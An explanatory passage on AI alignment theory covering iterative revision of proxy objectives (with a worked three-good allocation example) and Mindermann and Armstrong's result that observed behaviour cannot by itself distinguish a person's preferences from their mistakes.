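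A designer can also revise the objective as the work proceeds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show which attributes to include in each revision. If the proxy objective covers the attributes that add the most utility for the resources they use, small improvements in the proxy also improve true utility. This holds as long as the robot wastes nothing and the designer updates the proxy before other attributes would add more utility for the same resources.

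This method stops working when the leading attributes are equally sensitive, which may be well short of the best outcome. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a combined method does reach it. In each round, the proxy covers only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds everything else constant. Suppose x, y and z share 12 units of a resource, and the person's utility is ln x + ln y + ln z:

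| Round | Goods in the proxy | x | y | z | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 8 | 3 | 1 | 3.18 |
| 1 | x and z | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.11 |
| 2 | x and y | 3.75 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 4.15 |
| 3 | x and z | 4.125 | 3.75 | 4.125 | 4.16 |

The amounts approach the best division, which is four units of each good. The stated objective never covers more than two of the three goods, but the person has to watch all three and know which matters most at each point. The robot also has to know about the third good to leave it alone. The proof assumes that each further unit of a good is worth no more than the last and takes at least as much to produce.

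Marklund and colleagues also see promise in continual updating. The designer can respond to what the agent does, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn about the designer's wishes from the environment. They have not proved when this would avert a catastrophe.

### What behaviour leaves open

Any system that infers people's preferences from their behaviour has to allow for their mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong's 2018 paper *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish mistakes from preferences.

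Suppose a dispatcher always sends the van by the main road. She may want fast deliveries and choose well, want slow deliveries and always pick the worst route for that aim, or want nothing in particular and follow a habit. All three explanations predict the same choices in every situation, but she would need very different help in each case.

Mindermann and Armstrong describe a person by a reward function R and a decision procedure p, which turns the reward into behaviour π, so that p(R) = π. For any behaviour and any reward function, some decision procedure connects the two. The simplest such procedure produces that behaviour whatever the reward is. They assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. Whatever the observer does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half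 of the largest possible shortfall.

When several explanations fit the dispatcher's behavior equally well, choosing the simplest, as scientists often do, doesn't reveal what she wants. If simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, "she does what she does and wants nothing" is about as simple as any explanation of her behavior can be. Reversing both the reward and the decision procedure in an explanation barely changes its length, so simplicity can't even determine whether she wants speed or delay.

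These results hold for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. The further claim, that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the empty ones, is a conjecture. The argument for it is that a true account of human error would need a lot of detail. For example, it would have to include the fact that the last digits of people's social security numbers can affect how much they will pay for goods, and that the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

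Most current methods avoid the problem by assuming that people choose well apart from random noise, and that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. Systematic mistakes then look like preferences. Suppose someone hates getting wet but forgets their umbrella on nine rainy days out of ten. Under the usual formula, the odds of a choice are e raised to its advantage in value, so odds of nine to one imply that leaving the umbrella behind is worth 2.2 points more than taking it. Watching for another year only makes the system more confident in that conclusion.

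Mindermann and Armstrong think the task may still be possible. People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. The researchers call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a small set of them, together with enough data, would be enough to determine the rest. They cite one attempt that first assumes people behave almost rationally, then adjusts for people who make systematic errors.

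Inverse reward design already makes this kind of assumption, that designers choose objectives that work well in training. Assistance games need an assumption about how a person's actions reflect what they want. Both methods can therefore still be used despite the proof, but it does mean that their results are only as reliable as their assumptions about people.

A system that asks people what they want still has to make an assumption about their behaviour, because answering is also behaviour. It has to assume that people usually mean what they say, which is reasonable in everyday life and much weaker than assuming near-perfect rationality. Language models may also learn many of the shared assumptions from text in which people explain what others wanted and where they went wrong. This is consistent with the theorem, because the developer adds an assumption by trusting those explanations.

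Shared assumptions help less when people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, who asked people about Allais's choices between a certain million and a gamble. Participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A system that learned their preferences before the argument could have reached a different conclusion from one that learned them afterwards.
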